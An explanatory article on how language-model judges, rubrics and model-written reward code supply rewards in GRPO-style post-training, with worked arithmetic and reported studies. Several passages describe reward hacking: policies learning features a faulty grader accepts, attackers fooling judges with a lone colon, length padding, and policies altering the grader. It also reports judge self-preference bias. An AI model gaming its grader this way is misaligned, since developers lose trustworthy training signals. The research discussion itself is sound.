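# Language-model graders and model-written reward code in automated post-training

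## Where graders and reward code sit in a training run

Post-training is the training a language model gets after pretraining to make it useful and well behaved. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document convincingly, but it answers questions and follows instructions erratically. Developers then apply some mix of methods. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, lists three: supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, which pushes it towards answers that people or other models liked better; and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The term "post-training" originated at OpenAI and first came into wide public use with the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

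Reinforcement learning has grown fastest. Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power in early 2024 to about 55% by the end of 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so as to get more of it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a thermostat as its first example. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random, earns reward when the room is near 70°F, and after many rounds settles on heating when the room is cold. A language model, by contrast, starts with what it learned in pretraining, and its "action" is usually a whole written answer that receives a single reward. Developers also build the reward function and can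 change it, whereas classical reinforcement learning treats it as a fixed part of the environment. They used to write the function themselves or train it on human ratings. Increasingly, another language model writes the function or computes the reward directly.

### One prompt through one training step

A training task might pair the prompt "A recipe for four people needs two cups of rice. How many cups is that per person?" with the stored answer 1/2. The *policy* is the model being trained, and a *rollout* is one of its attempts at a task, from prompt to final output.

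The step begins with the policy answering the same prompt several times. Each token is sampled randomly, so the answers differ. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 16 answers per prompt, and DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 64. The arithmetic here uses eight.

Next, a *grader* gives each rollout a reward. The grader can be a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with 1/2, a separate model trained to output scores, or a *judge*, a language model prompted to grade the rollout. A reward from a fixed check, such as matching a known answer or passing tests, is called a *verifiable reward*. In the rice example, a rollout gets 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not.

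Raw rewards do not yet tell the training program how hard to push. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. The older method it modifies, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the group instead. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the de facto algorithm for training on verifiable rewards. The quantity it computes is the *advantage*:

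advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation (dividing by seven rather than eight) is 0.354. The success gets (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.354, or about 2.47, and each failure gets about −0.35. If six of the eight succeed, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.463, and each success gets only about 0.54.

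| Successes in eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.354 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.463 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.354 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

A rare success counts for more because each reward is compared with the group mean, which serves as a forecast. If the policy nearly always fails, a success lies far above the forecast and points to something the policy could do much more often. Another success adds little information once the policy mostly succeeds, and the occasional failure is then more informative. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the effect, since the standard deviation is small when nearly all attempts in a group get the same result.

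The exact figures depend on which standard deviation is used, which the formula in *DeepSeekMath* leaves open. *OR Else* (2026) lists that choice, along with group size and the diversity of rewards, among the things that affect the estimate. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) uses the population version, which here divides by eight, and derives that with 0/1 rewards, each success gets √((1 − *p*)/*p*) when a share *p* of the group succeeds. That gives 2.65 and 0.58 instead of 2.47 and 0.54.

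Some engineers leave out the division. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, warns that the division may bias training based on question difficulty, and describes a setting that turns it off. Without the division, the lone success would get 0.875 and each of the six would get 0.25, so the rare success would still weigh 3.5 times as much, down from 4.6 times.

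When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. This is true whether the policy failed all eight times or succeeded all eight times. It is also true when all eight rollouts fool a faulty grader, so training on that prompt does not move the policy back towards honest answers.

The step ends with an update to the policy's weights. The training program assigns each rollout's advantage to every token in it, then adjusts the weights so that tokens from above-average rollouts become more likely and tokens from below-average ones less likely. The grader's single score therefore affects every token, including those that had nothing to do with the result. GRPO as first published restrains the policy in two ways. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of any token, and a penalty on the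 KL divergence discourages the policy from drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. Many training runs now omit the penalty, and Hugging Face sets it to zero by default, citing several studies that found it inessential. Without the penalty, training for reward can move the policy further from the reference copy. The program then draws new rollouts from the updated policy and repeats the cycle.

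Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed this cycle for 0/1 rewards with the KL penalty and proved that the probability of success converges to a value above the reference model's. In the proof, "success" means a reward of 1, whether or not the grader was right to give it.

### Where a language model can enter

A language model can take part in this loop in five ways. As a judge, it works inside the loop and reads every rollout, which doesn't necessarily take much compute. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found that a small open-weight judge, Gemma 4 26B, used about half a second of one H100 graphics processor's time per rollout on medical questions, or roughly 14 processor-hours for 96,000 rollouts.

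Most of the other entries come before the run. A model can write the *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a judge checks one by one. It can also write the *reward code*, the program that computes the reward, including the tests, the parser that finds the final answer, and the formula that combines scores. Eureka (2023) had GPT-4 write reward code for simulated robots. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses both. Before any training, it builds a rubric and executable checks from each prompt, and it later merges their scores into one reward.

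A model can also design *shaping terms*, which are bonuses or penalties that developers add to the main reward to guide learning. Plesner and colleagues note that a developer might want to reward style, consistency or answer length as well as correctness. In the rice example, a shaping term might subtract a tenth of a point when the policy takes a page to do the division.

An agent, meaning a language model that runs commands and edits files over many steps, can handle the whole process, from choosing the prompts and setting up the grader to launching the run and reading the results. An *automated pipeline* is any training process in which models do steps that people used to do, such as grading or reward design.

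The effect of a mistake depends on where in the loop it happens. A judge's one-off error affects one rollout, while a parser bug affects every rollout whose answer takes a form the parser mishandles, until someone notices.

### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

A *false positive* is a bad answer that the grader accepts, and a *false negative* is a good answer that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, gives examples of both from training. A program that compares text may produce a false negative by rejecting "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2", which would fail a good rollout on the rice question. Attackers have produced false positives by getting language-model judges to approve a response that contained only a colon.

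Whether a reward is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. A rollout that reaches the correct answer, 1/2, through nonsense should be rewarded if the aim is only a correct final answer, but the reward is a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning.

The *false-positive rate* is the share of bad answers that the grader accepts, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of good answers that it rejects. If a judge accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones, a good answer earns 0.8 on average and a bad one earns 0.1. The policy learns from the gap between them, which has shrunk from 1 to 0.7. In general, the gap is 1 minus both rates, so if the rates add up to 1, the reward carries no information. If the errors depend only on whether the answer is good, subtracting the group mean removes the constant part of the error and leaves a weaker signal that still favors good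 answers, though dividing by the standard deviation complicates the exact factor.

Averages don't show how much a grading error matters within a single group, though. On a hard prompt where the grader rightly rejects seven rollouts and wrongly accepts the eighth, the bad answer gets an advantage of 2.47. On an easy prompt where the grader accepts seven rollouts and wrongly rejects the eighth, the good answer gets −2.47. Each false positive therefore does the most damage on prompts where the policy usually fails, while each false negative does the most damage on prompts where it usually succeeds.

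Errors often depend on some other feature of the answer, such as its format or opening words, and the policy can then learn to produce that feature. This is one way *reward hacking* arises, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a courier paid per parcel scanned as "delivered" could hack the reward by scanning parcels that are still in the van. A language model can do this without intending to cheat. If a rollout happens to contain a pattern the grader accepts, it gets a large advantage, and the update makes the pattern more common. As Gupta and Joshi put it, GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

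Reward hacking can occur without a false positive in the strict sense. If a shaping term rewards long explanations and the policy pads its answers, the code has measured length correctly, but the designer chose the wrong thing to reward. In other cases, the weakness lies outside the grader's verdict. Gupta and Joshi identify four points where errors enter the loop: wrong or incomplete stored answers, the step that extracts and compares the final answer, the checker or judge itself, and any access that lets the policy alter the grader or its surroundings.

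### How models came to supply the reward

This line of work began with human judgement. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and trained it on their choices, in Atari games and with simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a new behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the approach to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Its method became standard: human demonstrations, a reward model fitted to human comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human comparisons for harmlessness with those of a language model at Anthropic, which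 compared pairs of responses according to roughly ten written principles. Its choices, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, trained the model that supplied the reward. Language-model judges in the present sense arrived the next year, for evaluating chatbots rather than training them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, but had biases, including one towards whichever answer came first. Other researchers were soon using a model's scores directly as training rewards, a step that the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) credits to Lee and colleagues in 2023.

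The field's attention then shifted for a while to rewards that needed no judge. *Tulu 3* (2024) named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and replaced the reward model with a checking function. In January 2025, DeepSeek made large-scale training of this kind central to R1. The approach appealed partly because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a trained scoring model, which made longer runs safer, as Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. But fixed rules cover mathematics and code far better than medical advice or essays, and in July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues extended the method to questions without a single checkable answer. A strong language model wrote a separate rubric for each prompt, a smaller one graded the rollouts with it, and GRPO used the grades to update the model being trained. On HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics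 by physicians, the resulting model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a judge that gave only a score from 1 to 10. By 2026 developers were combining the two approaches, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports work in which a mix of rubric and verifiable rewards beat either alone. Lambert observes that training environments now rely heavily on language-model graders where no fixed check exists.

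## Choosing a grader and writing its rubric

A program check is enough for the rice question. It takes almost no compute and always returns the same verdict for the same answer. When it makes a mistake, it usually rejects a correct answer written in a form the developer didn't foresee. To grade an explanation of a diagnosis or a letter of complaint, a developer has to choose among several ways of using a model.

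### What each grader reads and where it errs

The simplest grader is a judge without a reference answer. It reads the prompt and the rollout and returns a verdict or a rating, typically from 1 to 10 (a Likert score). Setting one up takes little more than a prompt. But the judge must itself determine whether the answer is right, and fluent writing can lead it to accept a mistake. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example from a training run in which the policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-7B, accepted the answer.

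Giving the judge a trusted answer to compare against helps a great deal. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments on HealthBench, a policy trained on 1-to-10 ratings alone scored 23.9%, while one trained with a judge that was given a reference answer scored 31.7%. However, somebody has to collect the references, and the judge may mark down a good answer because it differs from the reference, or enforce a mistake in the reference. This grader suits questions whose known answer can be worded in too many ways for code to match.

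In *pairwise comparison*, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This is often easier than giving an essay an absolute score, but the order of the two answers can affect which one the judge picks.

A trained reward model learns from many such comparisons and then returns a score in a single pass, without writing any text, so it runs fast. Gunjal and colleagues say these models tend to pick up answer length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases by accident. Reward models also need a lot of data. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added 5,000 answers from stronger models to an equal number of the policy's own and found that the reward model did not guide the policy any better. They note that other teams succeeded with up to 20 million samples.

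A *rubric judge* checks the answer against written criteria. A person or a model must write these first, and the judge will miss whatever the criteria leave out.

| Grader | Reads | Returns | Work for eight rollouts | Usual error | Prefer it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program check | Answer; stored result or tests | Usually 0 or 1 | Eight program runs | Rejects unforeseen forms of a right answer | A fixed check captures what matters |
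| Judge with reference | Prompt, answer, trusted answer | Verdict or rating | Eight calls | Marks down good answers unlike the reference | Trusted answers exist but wording varies |
| Judge without reference | Prompt, answer | Verdict or rating | Eight calls | Accepts fluent mistakes | No reference exists and the judge is clearly better at the task than the policy |
| Pairwise comparison | Prompt, two answers | Winner or tie | 16 to 56 calls | Favours one position | Quality is easier to compare than to rate |
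| Trained reward model | Prompt, answer | Score | Eight passes, no text | Favours length and format | Preference data is plentiful and speed matters |
| Rubric judge | Prompt, answer, criteria | Verdict per criterion, or one rating | Eight calls, or eight per criterion | Misses what the criteria omit | Quality divides into checkable parts |

A program and a language-model judge work well together when the program checks whether the final answer is right and the judge assesses only what the program cannot. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes mathematics rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning steps, which go unpenalised when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

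### Using the judge's probabilities

A judge that rates from 1 to 10 produces more information than the rating it prints. Just before printing the number, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including each possible rating. The *expected score* averages over all of them:

expected score = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*)

Here *p*(*k*) is the probability of rating *k*, rescaled so that the ratings' probabilities add up to 1. For a yes/no criterion, with yes worth 1 and no worth 0, the expected score is simply the probability of "yes". Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two rollouts:

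| Rollout | Rating 6 | Rating 7 | Rating 8 | Most likely rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 7 | 7.35 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 7 | 6.75 |

Taking the most likely rating gives both rollouts a 7, and if all eight rollouts in a group tie like this, the prompt provides no learning signal for GRPO. Sampling a rating breaks the tie, but largely by chance, because a sampled rating varies around its mean by about 0.6 points, as much as the gap between A and B. Using the expected score removes that variation without an extra call.

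Averaging ratings by their token probabilities has practical limits. The developer needs access to those probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Some models split "10" into two tokens, the first of which is the same as the token for a rating of 1. A scale of 1 to 9 avoids this problem. When a judge writes out its reasoning before rating, the reasoning usually settles the rating, so nearly all the probability falls on one number. A developer who wants an average then has to sample several complete judgements.

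Finer scores can also lead GRPO to amplify trivial differences between rollouts. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences, so if seven rollouts score 7.00 and the eighth scores 7.02, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a lone success gets under 0/1 rewards. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, warn that noisy criterion scores become noisy advantages, especially when a prompt's rollouts have nearly identical rewards. Rounding the scores or leaving out the division keeps these small differences from having a large effect on the update.

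### Why pairwise judging costs more with GRPO

GRPO needs a number for each rollout, but a comparison only picks the winner of a pair. A rollout's reward is therefore the share of its comparisons that it won. Eight rollouts make 28 pairs, so a careful developer who compares each pair in both orders makes 56 calls instead of eight. A group of *G* rollouts takes *G*(*G* − 1) calls, which is 240 for 16 rollouts and 4,032 for 64. Each call also includes two answers instead of one.

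Judging each pair in only one order saves compute but can make the verdicts unreliable. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 pairwise judgements from four open-weight model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% when Gemma was the judge. A judge that chose at random would change its pick in half of them, so the order itself determined many of the verdicts. These models date from 2024, and stronger judges may be more consistent, but a developer would have to measure that.

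Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs fewer judge calls in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The policy writes one baseline answer by always taking its most likely next token. The judge compares each sampled rollout with that baseline twice, once in each order. A rollout earns 1 for winning both comparisons, 0.5 for winning one and 0 for losing both. Eight rollouts need 16 calls, and the number of calls grows in proportion to the group size. However, the rewards are coarse. If every rollout wins both comparisons, they all get 1 and the group provides no training signal, even if some rollouts are far better than others.

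### When judge and policy share a model family

A team training a Qwen model often has a larger Qwen model available to use as the judge. This pairing risks *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than they deserve.

A judge's bias toward its own model family is hard to measure because, if a Qwen judge prefers Qwen answers, those answers may actually be better. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and compared how often each family's answers won under a judge from the same family and under judges from the other three. All four families won more often under their own judge, with gains ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Counting only how often each judge preferred its own family's answers would have made Qwen look badly biased and Yi almost neutral, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers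 and Yi the weakest. Familiarity seems to explain part of the effect. Judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per token, and controlling for this shrank the family effect by 61%.

Precise criteria leave less room for taste, but judges can still favor their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned programmatically checkable instructions and unit tests into yes/no criteria, so they knew the right verdict for each one. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written the answer themselves. On coding tests, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to do so, but that ratio rests on few errors because GPT-5 got 97% of all verdicts right. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points.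 A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Those comparisons between models do not carry over directly to training. In GRPO, every rollout in a group comes from the same policy, so a bonus that the judge gives to all of them cancels out. But a judge that overlooks more of the policy's failures still weakens the signal. In the earlier example, accepting 50% more bad answers would cut the gap between good and bad answers from 0.7 to 0.65. The bias can also differ within a group, favouring whichever rollout reads most like the judge's own writing, and the policy would then drift towards that style.

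The evidence from actual optimisation is fairly reassuring about rewards. *DRT* (2026) trains models on images and text with a Qwen judge. Judges from two other families re-scored rollouts from the start, middle and end of a 200-step run, and the advantages computed from their scores correlated with Qwen's at 0.88 to 0.90. The judges had reference reasoning traces to compare against, which probably left less room for subjective judgement. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) optimises an agent's prompts instead of its weights. Where judges from two families disagreed, the one from the agent's own family was more lenient. The improvement still held under the outside judge, at 0.129 against 0.069, though on only 12 tasks.

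Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a less obvious reason to avoid using the same model as grader and policy. They gave a judge a favourite animal, through its prompt or through fine-tuning, and had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers. The policy that wrote the lists was a copy of the same small model and never saw any text about the animal. In 17 of 46 usable set-ups, the policy's own preference moved towards the judge's favourite, compared with a run whose judge preferred another animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from the other model family. Their reward was the judge's log-likelihood for the text, which probably carries more information about the judge's preferences than a yes/no verdict would. The same method also passed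 on a liking for rude or harsh answers.

A judge from another model family is therefore the safer default where one is good enough and affordable. A weak judge from another family may do more harm through ordinary errors than a capable judge from the same family would through bias.

### Drafting the criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., ICLR 2026), a strong model reads a question and its reference answer, then drafts a rubric. The prompt asks for 7 to 20 criteria, each with a short title, a one-sentence description, a weight and one of four categories. *Essential* criteria are facts or safety checks without which the answer fails, *important* ones cover key reasoning, *optional* ones cover style or extra depth, and *pitfalls* are likely mistakes. GPT-4o drafted rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini did so for a similar number of science prompts. The rubrics averaged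 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum.

One medical prompt describes a 65 kg man with severe acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, then recommends starting with about 150 because a rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why the first dose is partial, and fewer points each for showing the steps and using the patient's data. A judge can apply most of these criteria without knowing how to treat acidosis, because they contain the answer.

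That is why rubrics help weak judges most. With Qwen-7B as the judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% on a medical test with rubrics and 22.0% with ratings alone. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%. The pattern is not fully consistent, since rubrics added almost nothing with Qwen-14B.

Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over direct Likert scoring of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and up to 31% on HealthBench. The HealthBench gain deserves some caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the answers, although it graded them against physicians' criteria. The GPQA gain is smaller but is cleaner evidence because GPQA has an answer key.

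In the HealthBench experiment with the 23.9% baseline, the reference answers account for nearly two thirds of the improvement from reference-based rubrics, and turning them into criteria accounts for the rest. The policy reached 31.7% when the judge was shown the reference answer and 35.9% when it used rubrics drafted from reference answers. With rubrics drafted without references, the policy reached 32.0%.

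The choice of drafting model has a fairly small effect. Without references, rubrics by Qwen-7B led to a score of 31.9%, those by Qwen-72B to 32.7%, and those by GPT-4o to 34.2%, the best of the three. Rubrics by human experts led to 34.8%, slightly below model-written ones with references. This seems to conflict with *RubricBench* (2026), which found that judges did persistently worse with their own rubrics than with human ones, however much computation they used. But those judges derived their rubrics from the instruction alone, so access to a trusted answer may well explain the difference. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "concise" and "correct", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

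Source documents can take the place of reference answers when nobody has written any. Bhattarai and colleagues used about 100,000 questions drawn from scientific and technical documents, with 5 to 10 weighted criteria each, all written by the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. During training, a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, graded the rollouts with access to the source passage. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was given only the question, so it could not copy from the passage. Its score on unseen rubrics rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, while a version trained to imitate example answers scored 41.8%.

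The judge used in training also gave those scores, so it is unclear how much of the rise reflects better answers. Gains were smaller on tests with answer keys, at 8 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, 3 on MATH and 1 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The starting score on GPQA-Diamond was 24%, about what guessing among four options would give. Bhattarai and colleagues did only one training run, so it is unknown how much these gains would vary between runs.

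A good criterion covers one fact and states it, as Zhang and colleagues ask in their drafting prompt. "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" meets this standard, but "mentions the capital city of Canada" does not, because the judge would have to know the capital already. They also suggest that a model should fail about half the criteria. This makes sense for GRPO, because a criterion that every rollout passes, or every rollout fails, adds nothing to the reward differences within the group.

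Criteria also need clear boundaries. In the deep-research study, one judge was supposed to decide only whether a source was relevant. In all ten of its disagreements with a human, it withheld credit because the source did not also support a specific fact, even though another judge was already checking for that support.

### Turning verdicts into a reward

Gunjal and colleagues compare two ways of combining the verdicts. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge rules on each criterion and a formula adds up the weights:

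reward = Σ *w* × *c* ÷ Σ *w*

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *c* is 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not. The formula fails when some weights are negative. Take three merits worth 5, 3 and 2 and a fault worth −4. The weights add up to 6, so a response that earns the 5 and the 2 and avoids the fault would score 7/6, more than full marks. A simple repair is to give credit for avoiding each fault:

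reward = [Σ(merits) *w* × *c* + Σ(faults) |*w*| × (1 − *c*)] ÷ Σ|*w*|

For a fault, *c* is 1 if the response commits it. The denominator is now 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14.

| Criterion | Weight | Points if the response avoids the fault | Points if it commits the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit, satisfied | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Merit, missed | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Merit, satisfied | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fault | −4 | 4 | 0 |
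| **Reward** | | **11/14 = 0.79** | **7/14 = 0.50** |

An empty response would get 4/14, or 0.29, because it avoids the penalty. A developer who doesn't want that could subtract the penalty and divide by the positive weights alone, which gives 0.7 and 0.3 for the two responses in the table and 0 for an empty one. Under standard GRPO, the two formulas lead to the same training because, for any given prompt, their scores differ only by a shift and a scale factor, and the advantage calculation removes both. The choice matters when the developer leaves out the division by the standard deviation, sets negative scores to zero, or adds other rewards.

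The signs of rubric weights need checking by hand. Gunjal and colleagues print an example medical rubric that gives −1 to a statement true of a bad answer (it "does not mention" a risk) and a chemistry rubric that gives −1 to a statement true of a good answer (it "must not incorrectly assume" something). Code that subtracts a point whenever the judge answers "yes" would take a point from a chemistry response for avoiding the mistake. For their own explicit formula, they replaced the drafted numbers with a fixed weight for each category (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls) and phrased the pitfalls positively.

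In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This did best in their main comparison, perhaps because fixed weights are hard to get right. Weights seemed to matter little in a separate test, where the full rubrics led to a score of 37.2% on HealthBench and rubrics without category labels led to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so the range of criteria mattered more than their exact weights. Zhang and colleagues mention another variant in Kimi K2, a 2025 model by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, which critiques answers itself and weighs the criteria against its own priorities.

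The explicit formula leaves a record of which criteria each rollout met, which a developer can read when the reward rises suspiciously fast. It can also average out some of the judge's noise. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the reward falls by a factor of (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*². For the weights 5, 3, 2 and 4, that is 196 ÷ 54, or about 3.6, close to the factor of 4 that four equal weights would give. An error that affects all the criteria at once, such as a bias toward confident prose, does not average out.

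### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can work well at the start of training and stop helping later. Early on, many rollouts miss basic points, so the criteria easily separate better rollouts from worse ones. As the policy improves, more rollouts satisfy every criterion and receive the same score.

Zhang and colleagues argue that grading errors among the best answers do the most damage. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward ÷ β). If β is 0.2, an answer with a reward of 1 gets a factor 12 times as large as one with a reward of 0.5. A mistake about which answers deserve the top score therefore affects much of the policy's output, while a mistake among poor answers has little effect. In their calculations, a reward that ranked the top 10% correctly but misgraded everything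 else came close to the ideal result at moderate distances from the original model.

To fix this, they refine the rubric on strong answers. They use the current rubric to score a pool of answers from capable models. GPT-4.1 then compares the top two and adds what distinguishes them to the rubric, and the cycle repeats. In one example, two excellent answers about a patient with alarming symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer say urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

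They tested the rubrics by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and counting how often its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

| Training signal | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating strong answers, no rubric | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Rubrics written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
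| Refined on one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four diverse pairs of great answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The unrefined rubrics did worse than plain imitation in two of the three areas, which is a warning against relying on first drafts. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 both write the rubrics and pick the winners, to separate the quality of the rubric from differences in preference. The HealthBench score, which is based on physicians' criteria, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. But on pairs of strong answers, the most diverse refinement raised the rubric's agreement with GPT-4.1 from 40.3% to only 47.9%, counting ties as errors.

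Xu and colleagues go further and train the rubric writer. Their system, Rubric-ARM, consists of two copies of Qwen-3-8B, a writer that produces criteria for a prompt and a judge that uses them to choose between two answers. Both first learn to imitate examples, then take turns training while the other stays fixed. The judge earns a reward when its choice matches the recorded preference, plus a bonus for addressing each criterion in the required format. The writer earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the right choice. They take turns because otherwise each would have to adapt to a model that was still changing, and the judge goes first because its learning signal is less noisy.

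Across a set of reward-model benchmarks, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8%, against 70.1% for a similar system whose rubric writer and judge were trained separately by imitation, and 58.9% for the untrained model using the same two-step procedure. It also improved the policies that Xu and colleagues trained with it. But the writer is rewarded when this particular judge chooses correctly, so a criterion that suits the judge's habits is rewarded as much as one that captures quality. A criterion suited to one judge's habits may not work as well for a different judge.

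### One call per criterion or one call for all

The last choice is whether the judge should see the criteria together or one by one. Grading them together takes fewer calls. Bhattarai and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts for each of 64 prompts, so each training step took 2,048 calls even with one call per rollout, and these calls took up most of the running time. With 5 to 10 criteria per rubric, a separate call for each criterion would have raised the number to between 10,000 and 20,000.

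Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, tested judges on 3,486 single criteria and found that they were more accurate when they checked each criterion in a separate call instead of the whole list at once. Written reasoning also helped. Neither method makes judging easy, and on the harder cases GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56%, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3 reached 85%, but that score is probably inflated because o3 helped to set the reference labels for those cases.

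In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) show that a judge checking many rules at once can miss a violation it finds when checking one rule alone. They gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave. Each judge checked the rules both separately and all together. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules together.

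This was typical. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. When judges listed a verdict for every rule in one response, their overall conclusion almost always matched the list, so the leniency comes from judging each rule alongside the others, not from combining the verdicts. Many of the largest changes concerned style, such as being concise or warm, where one rule can reasonably temper another. But some affected rules that OpenAI ranks highest, including one that requires the model to stay within an agreed scope of action.

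The share of conversations where the overall verdict contradicted the separate ones rose from 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because Liao and colleagues count the whole set as violated if any separate check finds a violation. If each check raised a false alarm just 1% of the time, 57 independent checks would raise at least one in 44% of conversations. Liao and colleagues had no answer key to show which setting is closer to the truth, and they did not train a policy on either. But the rule-by-rule comparison, which does not depend on this arithmetic, shows the same leniency.

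Rubrics for a single prompt usually have far fewer criteria, and a weighted average reduces the effect, since excusing one fault changes the score only by that criterion's share of the points. Leniency harms GRPO training when it hides differences between rollouts. If the judge excuses a fault every time, the rollouts that avoided it get no credit.

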